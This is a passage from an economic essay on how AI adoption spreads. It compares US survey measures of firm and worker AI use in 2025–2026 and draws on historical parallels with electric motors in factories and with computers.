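A firm can spend $200,000 to redesign a process around an AI system. With today's version, the new process would save $60,000 a year, and the firm plans four years ahead. If it wants to use a later version, it has to pay for the redesign again. Starting now would save $240,000 over the four years, for a net gain of $40,000.

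Suppose a firm must spend $200,000 on a redesign to use a new system, which would then save it $60,000 a year for four years. Starting now gives a net gain of $40,000. If the savings available from new systems grow by 20 percent a year, waiting a year gives three years of savings at $72,000 and a net gain of $16,000, so the firm should start now. If they grow by 50 percent a year, waiting gives three years at $90,000 and a net gain of $70,000, so the firm should wait. Starting now and redesigning again a year later would lose money. Today's system is the same in both cases, and the firm delays in the second only because it expects faster progress.

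Ignoring interest, waiting one year beats starting now and keeping the same system when

g > 1 / (N − 1)

where g is the yearly growth in savings and N the number of years the firm plans for. With four years the threshold is 33 percent, and with ten it is 11 percent. A firm that plans further ahead has more reason to wait, because it would be stuck with the early version for longer.

The result depends on the cost of upgrading. If the firm could switch to each new version for free, starting now would bring in $487,500 over the four years at 50 percent growth, and waiting would only lose the first $60,000. AI falls between these two cases. Replacing the model behind a chatbot costs almost nothing, so a firm whose staff use one has no reason to wait. A process with human checks where a particular model tends to fail may need rebuilding when the next model fails elsewhere. Waiting should therefore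 delay intensive, redesigned uses more than casual ones. The example also leaves out a drawback of waiting, which is that the firm learns nothing about how to use the technology.

Comin and Mestieri's growth model in *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) gives firms another reason to delay adoption, because a given version of a technology becomes cheaper to adopt as the technological frontier advances. A firm that would be content with this year's system can get it for less next year.

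Hybrid corn provides little evidence for the waiting explanation. Farmers bought new seed every spring, so planting a hybrid one year didn't stop them from planting a better one the next. Sutch thinks farmers were right to adopt slowly in the early 1930s because hybrids weren't yet worth their price, not because it made sense to postpone a worthwhile purchase.

All three explanations can produce almost the same curve, so a good fit doesn't show which of them is driving adoption. But they have different implications if capability starts improving faster. Copying alone implies no change in adoption, falling costs imply faster adoption, and waiting implies a delay followed by a rush once progress slows or upgrades become cheap. In practice, adoption probably reflects some mixture of the three, so a forecaster can't assume that a steeper capability curve always steepens the adoption curve.

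### How long technologies take to reach countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) measures how long whole countries take to adopt a technology after its invention. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds an average lag of 45 years, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

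Few countries have two hundred years of user counts, so this line of research uses national totals, such as the number of telephones or the tonnes of steel made in a certain type of furnace. The curves for different countries look like copies of one curve, moved sideways or up and down. A sideways shift gives the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in the country, which comes before widespread use. A downward shift means the country uses the technology less intensively than others, even after allowing for its income.

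Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, applied the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. Fink and colleagues extended the list to 31 technologies, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile networks, and found an average of 41 years. Their average lags range from 117 years for mechanical spindles, invented in 1779, to 2 years for 4G networks. Across their sample, a technology invented a century later than another has a lag about two-thirds shorter. An overall average of about 40 years therefore doesn't describe the lag for either old or new technologies, and most of the countries in the sample are poor.

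Newer technologies don't always spread faster, though. Fink and colleagues put the lag at 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars. These lags are long partly because the researchers count from the first silicon cell in 1954 and a General Motors prototype of 1973, both long before the products could compete on cost. For 4G they count from the commercial launch in Norway in 2009, when the technology already worked. Counting from the laboratory therefore includes years when the capability was still missing, which counting from the launch leaves out. A forecaster of AI adoption could likewise count from the first neural networks, from ChatGPT, or from the first agent that reliably finished a day's work.

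### Adoption without a ceiling

Countries differ both in when they adopt a technology and in how much they then use it. Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries the gap in adoption lags between Western and non-Western countries has narrowed, while the gap in intensity of use has widened. The average non-Western country uses a technology at 47 percent of the Western level, and the shortfall is larger for recent inventions than for old ones. In their model, these two trends reproduce about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between 1820 and 2000. By the late twentieth century, the remaining differences between countries were mostly in how much they used the technologies they had.

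Fink and colleagues confirm the widening for technologies invented before 1990 but report the opposite for mobile networks, with developing economies at 135 percent of the rich-country level for 4G. However, the mobile data include everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it, which is closer to a measure of availability than of intensity.

Intensity also changes the shape of the curve. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. They found that technologies don't follow a logistic path once the data include how much each adopter uses them. The reason is partly arithmetical. The share of firms with a telephone can't pass 100 percent, but the number of calls can keep growing for decades after every firm has one. The curve that Fink and colleagues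 fit has no ceiling at all:

ln(use) = β1 + β2 × t + β3 × ln(t − τ − D)

where τ is the year of invention, D the adoption lag, and the βs are numbers estimated from the data. The last term gives fast growth soon after arrival, which then fades. If β3 were 2, it would add about 40 percent a year five years after arrival and 4 percent a year after fifty. The middle term keeps use growing after that. Fitting an S to such data would make a forecaster expect an end to growth that never comes.

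Griliches measured the adoption of hybrid corn as the share of corn acreage planted with it. That share rises both when new farmers try the seed and when existing users plant more of it, and it can't exceed 100 percent. The share of work done with AI would be a similar measure, but most surveys of firms record only whether a firm uses AI, not how much.

### Two readings and a choice of ceilings

US data on firms' use of AI show how little the early part of an adoption curve reveals about where it will end. Kent Applied, which tabulates the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey, puts the share of firms using AI at 17.3 percent for November 3 to 16, 2025 and 24.6 percent for September 21 to October 4, 2026. The first figure is close to the Bureau's own. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports 18 percent for November 2025 to January 2026, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms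 With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 17 to 20 percent between December and early May.

Earlier readings don't belong on the same curve because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025, from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A chart by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* shows no size class of firm above about 13 percent in September 2025, under the old wording, so the 17.3 percent must come from the new one. In *Firms using AI*, Poleg warns against treating the jump as growth. A logistic curve fitted across the break would be far too steep.

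Two readings determine only two of the three numbers in the logistic formula, so the forecaster has to assume the third. Each row of the table shows an assumed ceiling and the speed that makes the curve pass through both readings.

| Assumed ceiling | Speed (b) | October 2028 | October 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 47% | 80% |
| 60% | 0.61 | 42% | 56% |
| 40% | 0.84 | 36% | 40% |
| 30% | 1.37 | 30% | 30% |

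In the first row, the odds of use, share / (K − share), were 0.209 at the first reading and 0.326 at the second. Their logarithm rose by 0.44 in 0.88 years, which gives b = 0.50 a year. Two more years at that rate take the odds to 0.89, or a share of 47 percent. With a ceiling of 40 percent, the second reading is already past the midpoint and growth is about to slow.

Readings between these two dates hardly help to tell the two ceilings apart. Halfway between them, the curve with a 100 percent ceiling is at 20.7 percent and the one with a 40 percent ceiling is at 21.0, a difference too small for any survey of this kind to detect reliably. Even in April 2027 the two curves would be little more than a point apart, at 29.6 and 28.3 percent. The ceiling starts to show in the data only once growth has clearly slowed, and by then a forecast is much less useful. Griliches had far better data, covering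 most of the curve in many states, and still set some ceilings much too low.

A single curve for all firms is also a simplification. Griliches pointed out that a sum of logistic curves isn't usually logistic, and that combining areas which started at different times makes adoption look slower than it was in any of them. American firms differ at least as much as the corn-growing areas he studied. In Willison's chart, adoption among firms with 250 or more employees is 40.7 percent, averaged over six surveys. An overall ceiling of 40 percent would therefore require the small firms that make up most of the total to stay well behind the large ones.

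Better evidence on the ceiling has to come from outside the adoption data. For corn, that evidence was the profit a farmer could expect. For AI, it would be the share of firms for which the gain per use, after accounting for the need to check the output, exceeds the cost of setting up. That share rises as models become more capable and reliable, so a fixed ceiling estimated from the AI of 2026 would repeat the mistake with Louisiana's corn, even if it correctly counted the firms that today's systems can help.

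The ceiling on adoption may matter less for economic output than its prominence in such forecasts suggests. Total use is reach multiplied by intensity, the average use per adopter. If intensity doubles every year, total use in October 2028 is 7.7 times the October 2026 level with a ceiling of 100 percent and 5.8 times with a ceiling of 40 percent. If intensity grows by half each year, the multiples are 4.3 and 3.3. Raising the ceiling from 40 to 100 percent therefore increases total use by about a third, while raising annual growth in intensity from 50 to 100 percent increases it by more than three-quarters.

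## How widely and how heavily AI is used at work

Published estimates of the share of firms that used AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. These estimates can all be right because the surveys differ in who responds, which firms are covered, and what counts as use. Americans spend about 5 percent of their total working time using AI, according to the latest data.

### Three counts of firms

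The lowest estimate comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In the latest figures from Kent Applied, a quarter of businesses had used AI in at least one function in the previous two weeks. The survey represents all US businesses with employees, most of which are small. According to Willison, the Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation, 200,000 every two weeks.

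Ramp, whose platform companies use to manage their spending, measures adoption from payments instead. It counts a business as an adopter in any month when the business pays for an AI product or service. Benaich puts the share of adopters in September 2026 at 55.9 percent, based on data from more than 85,000 US businesses. Payment records don't depend on what a manager knows or remembers, but they include subscriptions that nobody uses and miss free tools and AI features built into other software.

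Ramp's customers also aren't representative of American businesses. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, finds that industry matters much more than size in Ramp's data. Adoption is highest in software and publishing, followed by finance, and lowest in construction, hotels and restaurants. A sample with too many software companies and too few restaurants would therefore overstate the overall adoption rate. The post concludes that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI, but a sample of one company's customers can't show that.

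The highest estimate comes from a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. Benaich notes that McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between May 4 and June 8, and that 36 percent of them worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world output, but this doesn't correct for the large number of respondents from very large companies.

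Large companies have an advantage on any question about "at least one function". Suppose that every department in every company has a 20 percent chance of using AI. A business with one department then counts as an adopter 20 percent of the time. For a business with ten departments, the chance is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

or 89 percent, although AI use is no more common in its departments than in the small firm. Departments of the same company influence each other, so the real effect is smaller. It still pushes surveys of large organisations towards 100 percent long before most of their departments use AI.

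| Source | Who answers | What counts as use | Newest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% (October 19 to November 1, 2026) |
| Ramp | Nobody (payment records of US customers) | A payment for an AI product during the month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives in four countries | Any current use by the firm | 69% (November 2025 to January 2026) |
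| McKinsey | Respondents in 97 countries, many at very large organisations | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% (May to June 2026) |

### What changed in the Census series

The Census survey is the best source on American firms as a whole, but the Bureau has changed its question twice. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of firms said in September 2023 that they had used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said so by late 2025. The figure jumped to about 18 percent when the Bureau broadened the question in November 2025.

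The old wording left out a lot of ordinary use. A plumbing company that wrote its emails with a chatbot could truthfully say it didn't use AI to produce its services. In the Bureau's survey of late 2025 and early 2026, 85 percent of firms using generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) named writing or editing documents and email among their main uses, while only 13 percent named coding.

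The break was sharpest for large firms, which have more departments outside production. About 12 percent of firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI under the old question in September 2025, and about 30 percent did under the new one in early 2026. Some of that increase is real growth, but the data don't show how much came from the change in wording.

The figures from November 2025 to early October 2026 are comparable with each other. Over that period, Willison's six-survey average for firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 30 to 40.7 percent. The same average for all firms, computed from Kent Applied's figures, rose from 17.9 to 23.3 percent, about half as many percentage points. Firms with one to four employees are at 23.3 percent, slightly ahead of those with five to 19, so adoption doesn't increase steadily with size.

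The second change came in October 2026, when the Bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence or SI", noting that this was formerly known as AI. The change followed an executive order on the "era of super intelligence". The Bureau also changed the examples of use. Respondents at a business such as a bakery might well hesitate to report that it uses "super intelligence".

The survey rotates through groups of firms, so the effect of the new wording can be checked by comparing each group's answers before and after the change. The firms that answered for October 5 to 18, the first period with the new wording, had last answered twelve weeks earlier. Their adoption rate rose 2.4 points, from 21.8 to 24.2 percent, after rising 2.3 points in the previous twelve weeks. The next group's rate rose 2.6 points, after rising 1.8. The new wording therefore had no visible effect, though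 a change in underlying growth could be hiding a small one.

The rotation also explains some apparent reversals. The national rate fell from 18.9 percent in late January to 17.5 percent two weeks later, but the two surveys went to different firms. The rate among firms in the second survey had been 17.3 percent twelve weeks before, so it had hardly changed.

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and the answers have been a decent short-term forecast. According to the Federal Reserve, about 9 percent of firms expected to at the start of 2025, and about that share were using it at the end of June. The Bureau reports that between 20 and 23 percent expected to in the surveys from December 2025 to early May 2026. By November 1 the rate was 25.0 percent, at least two points above the expected rate in any of those surveys.

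### Firms and workers

The Census rate gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 30,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the 18 percent of firms that used AI from November 2025 to January 2026 employed 32 percent of workers.

A simple example reproduces both numbers. Take 90 firms with 5 workers each, of which 16 percent use AI, and 10 firms with 200 workers each, of which 36 percent do. The share of firms that use AI is 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 36, or 18 percent. The small firms have 450 workers in all and the large ones 2,000, so the share of workers at firms that use AI is

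(450 × 0.16 + 2,000 × 0.36) / 2,450 ≈ 0.32

or 32 percent. For a forecast of national output the second figure is usually more useful, because large firms produce more. But it counts everyone at those firms, including people who have never opened an AI tool.

Weighting explains only part of the difference between surveys. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 78 percent of US firms in the executive survey, which covered the same months, used AI. TechInformed, summarising the Federal Reserve's comparison of these surveys, describes what appears to be the same 78 percent as the share of the labour force at firms that have adopted AI. If that description is right, the comparable Census figure is 32 percent, which still leaves a gap of 46 percentage points.

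The Federal Reserve's explanations for differing survey answers include how the question is phrased, how much use respondents think is worth mentioning, what they know about their colleagues' habits, and a wish to look modern. A chief executive who has heard of a trial in one office may report that the company uses AI, while the person filling in a government form reports that it doesn't.

Workers' own answers suggest that the Census survey misses some AI use. In November 2025, about 41 percent of American workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, but the firms that reported using AI employed only 32 percent of workers. Even if everyone at those firms used it, another 9 percent of workers would have to be using it at employers that didn't report any use. Some of them work outside the Census survey's scope, for example in government, and the question put to workers, unlike the Census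 question, has no two-week limit. But some are probably using a chatbot that their employer doesn't know about or doesn't think worth reporting.

### A firm where AI touches 1 percent of the work

At a hypothetical manufacturer, 200 employees each work 40 hours a week, and 20 of them, in marketing and administration, use a chatbot for four hours a week each. The manufacturer would count as an AI user in a survey of firms, but only 10 percent of its workers use AI, and they use it for 80 of the firm's 8,000 weekly hours, or 1 percent.

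| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Census Bureau, share of firms | A firm that uses AI |
| Ramp (if the firm is a customer and pays for the chatbot) | A firm that uses AI |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | 200 workers at a firm that uses AI |
| Survey of workers | 20 users among 200 workers, or 10% |
| Share of working hours | 1% |

If the same twenty people tripled their use, the last row would rise to 3 percent and nothing else in the table would change. If the firm cancelled its subscription and those people switched to a free chatbot, Ramp would stop counting the firm as an adopter, even though the work went on as before.

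Many real adopters probably look like this one. In the Census data that Tabarrok reports, 64 percent of firms using AI had changed nothing about their business to use it, 15 percent had trained staff, and 15 percent had built new workflows. AI had performed a task that an employee used to do at only 10 percent of the firms using it. Of those firms, 7.1 percent said that AI had taken over a large number of tasks, up from 2.4 percent two years earlier. Since 18 percent of all firms use AI, about one US firm in 800 reported that AI had taken over a large number of tasks.

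### Hours of use

The best data on how heavily workers use generative AI come from a nationally representative survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* shows that 40.5 percent of employed respondents used generative AI for work in the latest results, from August 2026. Workers spent 5.3 percent of all work hours using it, and it saved 2.1 percent of all work hours.

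The hours are approximate. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* explains that respondents choose from ranges, such as one to four hours a day, and that the researchers take the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals their answers allow. Someone who used AI for one to four hours on each of five days could have used it for 5 to 20 hours in total, and is counted as using it for 12.5 hours.

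The August figures are lower than those from the spring. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), the share of workers using generative AI rose every quarter from 31.0 percent in late 2024 to 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. A drop of almost five points is more than chance should produce in simple random samples of roughly 3,500 workers per wave, but these workers come from a commercial online panel, whose make-up can vary. People may have cut back over the summer, or the tracker may count users slightly differently. The series also dipped by about two points in late 2024 and then recovered.

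Figures for the second quarter make it possible to work out how heavily users rely on AI. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2 percent of workers had used it for work in the previous week, and it assisted 6.3 percent of all work hours. If users work average hours, that is

6.3 / 39.2 ≈ 0.16

or 16 percent of their time, about six and a half hours in a 40-hour week. That is far more than the hour and a half that executives report for themselves.

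The same calculation for late 2024, with 28.2 percent of workers and 4.1 percent of hours, gives 14.5 percent of users' time. Total hours of AI use grew by about 54 percent, with the number of users up 39 percent and hours per user up about 11 percent. The split between the two is rough because the late-2024 figures may be a quarter apart. It still suggests that the growth came mainly from new users, while the forecasts of large economic effects depend on existing users doing much more with AI.

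The survey also allows an estimate of gain per use. It asks users how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, and in the second quarter the reported savings came to 2.2 percent of all work hours. People spent 6.3 percent of work hours using AI, and by their answers the same work would have taken 8.5 percent without it, a saving of about 26 percent. The August figures give 28 percent. These are the users' own guesses, and similar guesses were far off in METR's first trial.

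Hours are also becoming a worse measure of how intensively people use AI. An employee who spends ten minutes giving instructions to an agent that then works for three hours gets more work out of AI than one who spends an hour chatting with it, but reports less use. The number of tokens generated captures some of this difference. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top tenth of its business customers by AI usage generate 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical customers, and that the gap is widening. But token counts can overstate the work done, since an agent that repeats itself without making progress also generates many tokens.

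**Comparison with the PC and the internet.** The Harvard tracker estimates that generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* more cautiously reports that adoption has been as rapid as PC adoption in the 1980s. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption rate that AI reached in two.

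These comparisons cover only how many people use each technology. Employers had to buy a PC for each desk and teach people to use it, whereas generative AI runs on computers and internet connections that were already in place. Its faster early spread is weak evidence of how soon it will take up as much of the working day as the PC eventually did.

### Differences between people who do the same work

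National averages hide large differences between tasks. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers for their occupation, then showed them that occupation's ten most important tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Respondents marked the tasks they actually did and the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. Their answers give an adoption rate for each task among the people who do it.

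The researchers call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20 percent of workers use generative AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent use it in only one out of six. No task has an adoption rate above 70 percent. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) adds that fewer than 3 percent of tasks have an adoption rate of 50 percent or more among the people who do them.

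Task exposure ratings account for between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the rating. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than the ratings suggest, which Bick and colleagues attribute to weaker technology skills and to compliance and privacy rules. People with a lot of freedom in their jobs use it more.

Ratings can't explain why two people with the same task use AI differently, because the task has the same rating for both. The frontier of capability can't explain it either, because the same AI systems are on the market for both. The difference could come from their employers' rules, differences in the work that a shared task description hides, or experience with AI. There is some evidence for experience. People who have used generative AI for longer use it for more tasks, and people whose job includes one task where AI is popular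 are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. If learning explains this pattern, use per worker should keep rising for a while even if the models stop improving.

### Observed exposure

AI companies can see directly what people do with their products, which avoids the problem of memory. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), writing for Anthropic, combine such records with exposure ratings in a measure they call observed exposure. They start with the O*NET tasks of about 800 occupations. A task counts as covered if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as exposed, directly or with extra software, and if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude, Anthropic's AI system. For each job, they then add up

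(share of working time spent on the task) × (weight)

over the covered tasks. The weight is 1 if Claude does the task automatically and 0.5 if it only helps a person do it.

Suppose a bookkeeper spends 30 percent of her time entering invoices, 20 percent writing to customers, 30 percent reconciling accounts and 20 percent meeting clients. Suppose also that Claude enters invoices automatically for many users, helps others write letters, could reconcile accounts but rarely does, and can't attend meetings. Automated tasks count fully and assisted tasks count half, so her job's observed exposure is 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5, or 40 percent. Based on the exposure ratings alone, the figure would be 80 percent if a language model could do all three desk tasks without extra software.

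The gap is wide in real data too. Computer and mathematical occupations have an exposure rating of 94 percent but an observed exposure of 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent, while 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have zero observed exposure. Some of the gap comes from missing capability, and some from legal limits, software requirements or the need for human checks. For example, authorising drug refills is rated as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it.

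The 75 percent is based on which tasks pass a threshold of use, so it is neither the share of programming that AI does nor the share of programmers who use it. A task passes once people use Claude for it enough, whether that is half the people who do the task or one in a hundred. The feasibility ratings also date from early 2023, so work that only newer models can do may not count as feasible, however often people use Claude for it.

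A further objection comes from Bick and colleagues, who conclude that job-level measures built from chat records, including Massenkoff and McCrory's, are probably inaccurate. An AI company sees the text of a conversation but usually not the user's occupation, so software has to guess which job's task the conversation belongs to, and it tends to choose generic tasks. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written materials, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations with 2.4 percent of workers. Most of that editing is probably part of another task, such as writing a legal brief or a management report. The researchers also compared usage data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft with their own survey, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4.

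Observed exposure also covers only Anthropic's Claude, which programmers favour. In August 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 36 percent of the Claude conversations that Appel and colleagues analysed. An accountant's use of ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot does not count towards the score for accountants. Covering only one product also makes changes over time hard to interpret. In Ramp's data, Anthropic gained customers sharply in early 2026 and became the provider that the most businesses pay. When firms switch to Claude from a competitor, observed exposure can rise even if nobody uses more AI.

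## How electricity, computers and the internet spread

In 1899 electric motors supplied a little under 5 percent of the power that drove machines in American factories. Americans now use generative AI for about the same share of their working hours. Motors took another twenty years to reach half of factory power, and factory productivity surged only after that. People who expect a slow economic payoff from AI therefore often cite electricity, while those who expect a fast one are more likely to cite the internet, which reached half of American homes within a decade of the first popular web browser.

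### Electric motors in American factories

Motors could do factory work long before most factories used them. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) dates Edison's first central generating stations to 1881. The first commercial station in the United States opened on Pearl Street in New York on September 4, 1882, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. The motors of the time usually had less than one horsepower, but *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how quickly they improved. By late 1886, 250 of the engineer Frank Sprague's motors, with up to 15 horsepower each, were running in American cities. In 1895 a single motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms.

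The price of electric power was slower to fall. After inflation, it dropped by 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, 6.8 percent a year over the next decade, and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. The price fell by more than three-quarters from 1902 to 1920.

The table shows how far factories adopted motors and how their productivity changed. The productivity figures come from the economist John Kendrick's estimates, with 1899 set to 100.

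| Year | Motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 87 | 111 |
| 1899 | just under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Between 1899 and 1919 electric motors came to supply more than half of factory power, but output per hour rose by only 1.2 percent a year, and output per unit of capital fell by 30 percent over the period. In the next ten years output per hour rose by 72 percent. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity also rose, from less than 1 percent a year over the previous three decades or so to more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

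Homes were slow to electrify too. About 3 percent had electric light in 1899, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to David's 1990 paper. The 1940 census found electric light in 78.7 percent of homes.

### Why the gain waited

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Other belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work went in. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were working, and turning them used a third to three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room stopped, and sometimes the whole factory.

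The earliest electric factories replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts, so nothing changed on the factory floor. The switch helped mills that wanted to draw power from a distant river, and small workshops, whose small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel.

From the 1890s some firms split the shafting up and gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement that engineers called group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady ran 43 motors this way. A department could now switch off its motor when it had no work, and factories typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving came to

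0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075

or less than 1 percent of costs. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, makes the same point about the competition between motors and steam: motors could hardly win on energy costs, so they had to offer something that steam couldn't easily do.

Unit drive gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a manufacturer could place machines in the order of the work, move them when the product changed, and run cranes overhead. Buildings no longer had to carry heavy shafting or stack their floors close to an engine, so firms could put up light, single-storey plants. A breakdown stopped only one machine. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports circulated among engineers who were ahead of ordinary practice,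 so they probably describe the better cases.

By 1904 most engineers in the field expected unit drive to win, at least for large tools. It did not become the usual system until the 1920s, mainly because the old factories still worked. Suppose a steam-driven plant makes a product for $80 a unit in wages, materials and fuel. A new electric plant would make it for $60, plus $30 a unit for the building and machines. A manufacturer who needs a new factory will choose the electric one, because a new steam-driven plant would cost $110 a unit in all. A manufacturer who already owns the steam plant will keep it, because $80 is less than the $90 total for a new electric plant. The best electric factories therefore appeared first where demand was booming and firms had to build, as in tobacco, fabricated metals and transport equipment. Elsewhere, firms waited for their old buildings to wear out.

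Toolmakers also had to redesign machines they had built for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products to take a motor. Factory architects and electrical engineers had to learn the new layouts one site at a time. In 1909 factories still generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity. Ten years later they bought the power for 57 percent of it from utilities, whose electricity had become much cheaper. Some utilities also helped factories convert. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation work for free.

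### How much of the surge came from motors

A simple model of adoption can't reproduce the timing. If electrification cuts a factory's costs by a proportion c, and electrified factories make a share s of all output, average cost relative to the old system is

1 − c × s

If c is 0.25, a generous reading of the engineers' reports, and s is motors' share of factory power, then the rise in that share from 25 to 53 percent between 1909 and 1919 should have raised productivity by about 8 percent, and the rise from 53 to 78 percent in the 1920s by about another 8 percent. Measured TFP in manufacturing rose by about 2 percent in the first decade and nearly 70 percent in the second. David notes that, algebraically, a cost-saving technology adds most to growth after it passes 50 percent adoption. That is also true in this model, but the peak contribution is less than 1 percent a year.

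The share of power from electric motors is a poor guide because it counts a motor turning an old shaft the same as one in a redesigned plant. David therefore looked at motors that drove individual tools and machines. Comparing industries, he linked about half of the acceleration in manufacturing TFP growth, roughly 2.5 of 5 percentage points, to growth in the capacity of these motors. This is a correlation, and expanding industries were also the ones that built new plants, so some of that half may be due to new plants in general.

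The rest of the gain came from other sources, including continuous chemical processes and shift work. David and Wright particularly emphasise the price of labour. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year before 1914. After 1920 the hourly industrial wage was 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. Firms had a strong reason to save labour just as an investment boom gave them the chance to build. Without that coincidence the gain might have been smaller or come later.

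David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, look for the same pattern outside the United States. British industry electrified later than American industry, after Parliament set up a body in 1926 to build a national grid, and caught up by the end of the 1930s. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937. In Japan, manufacturing TFP growth peaked at 4.3 percent a year in the 1920s. Small weaving workshops there, which had never been able to afford steam power, went straight from hand looms to electric ones. Countries that electrified later could copy the finished system and skip much of the trial and error.

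The dates are open to dispute, though. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, separated the long-run trend in output per hour from the business cycle. They found that the American trend sped up mostly between 1906 and 1924, so part of the 1920s boom was cyclical. In 1906 motors supplied between a tenth and a quarter of factory power, which makes the wait for productivity gains shorter than in David's account. Productivity growth in Britain and Japan sped up later, in line with their slower electrification, but Germany's growth between the wars was no faster than in its earlier good periods.

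According to *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, manufacturing produced 83 percent of total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the private nonfarm economy between 1919 and 1929, but overall TFP grew even faster from 1929 to 1941, when transport, utilities and distribution also improved. A forecaster who dates electricity's economic effect to the 1920s is therefore relying on one sector and one decade of a longer, uneven rise.

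### Computers and Solow's remark

For computers, the capability curve is usually a price curve. In the 1980s and 1990s, the cost of a given amount of computing power fell by about 20 percent a year, or almost 90 percent in a decade. One measure of adoption is computers' share of the value of the services that American businesses got from all their equipment. That share rose from 0.56 percent in 1979 to 4.9 percent in 1985, 13.8 percent in 1990 and 18.4 percent in 1992.

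As computers spread, TFP growth fell from about 1.45 percent a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04 percent a year between 1966 and 1989. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David replied that an observer in 1900 could have written the same of dynamos (electric generators).

Part of the answer to Solow is that computers were everywhere but there weren't many of them, relative to the size of the economy. Growth accounting, the method that separates TFP from the effect of extra capital, also works for a single type of equipment. Each type adds

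(its share of national income) × (the growth rate of its stock)

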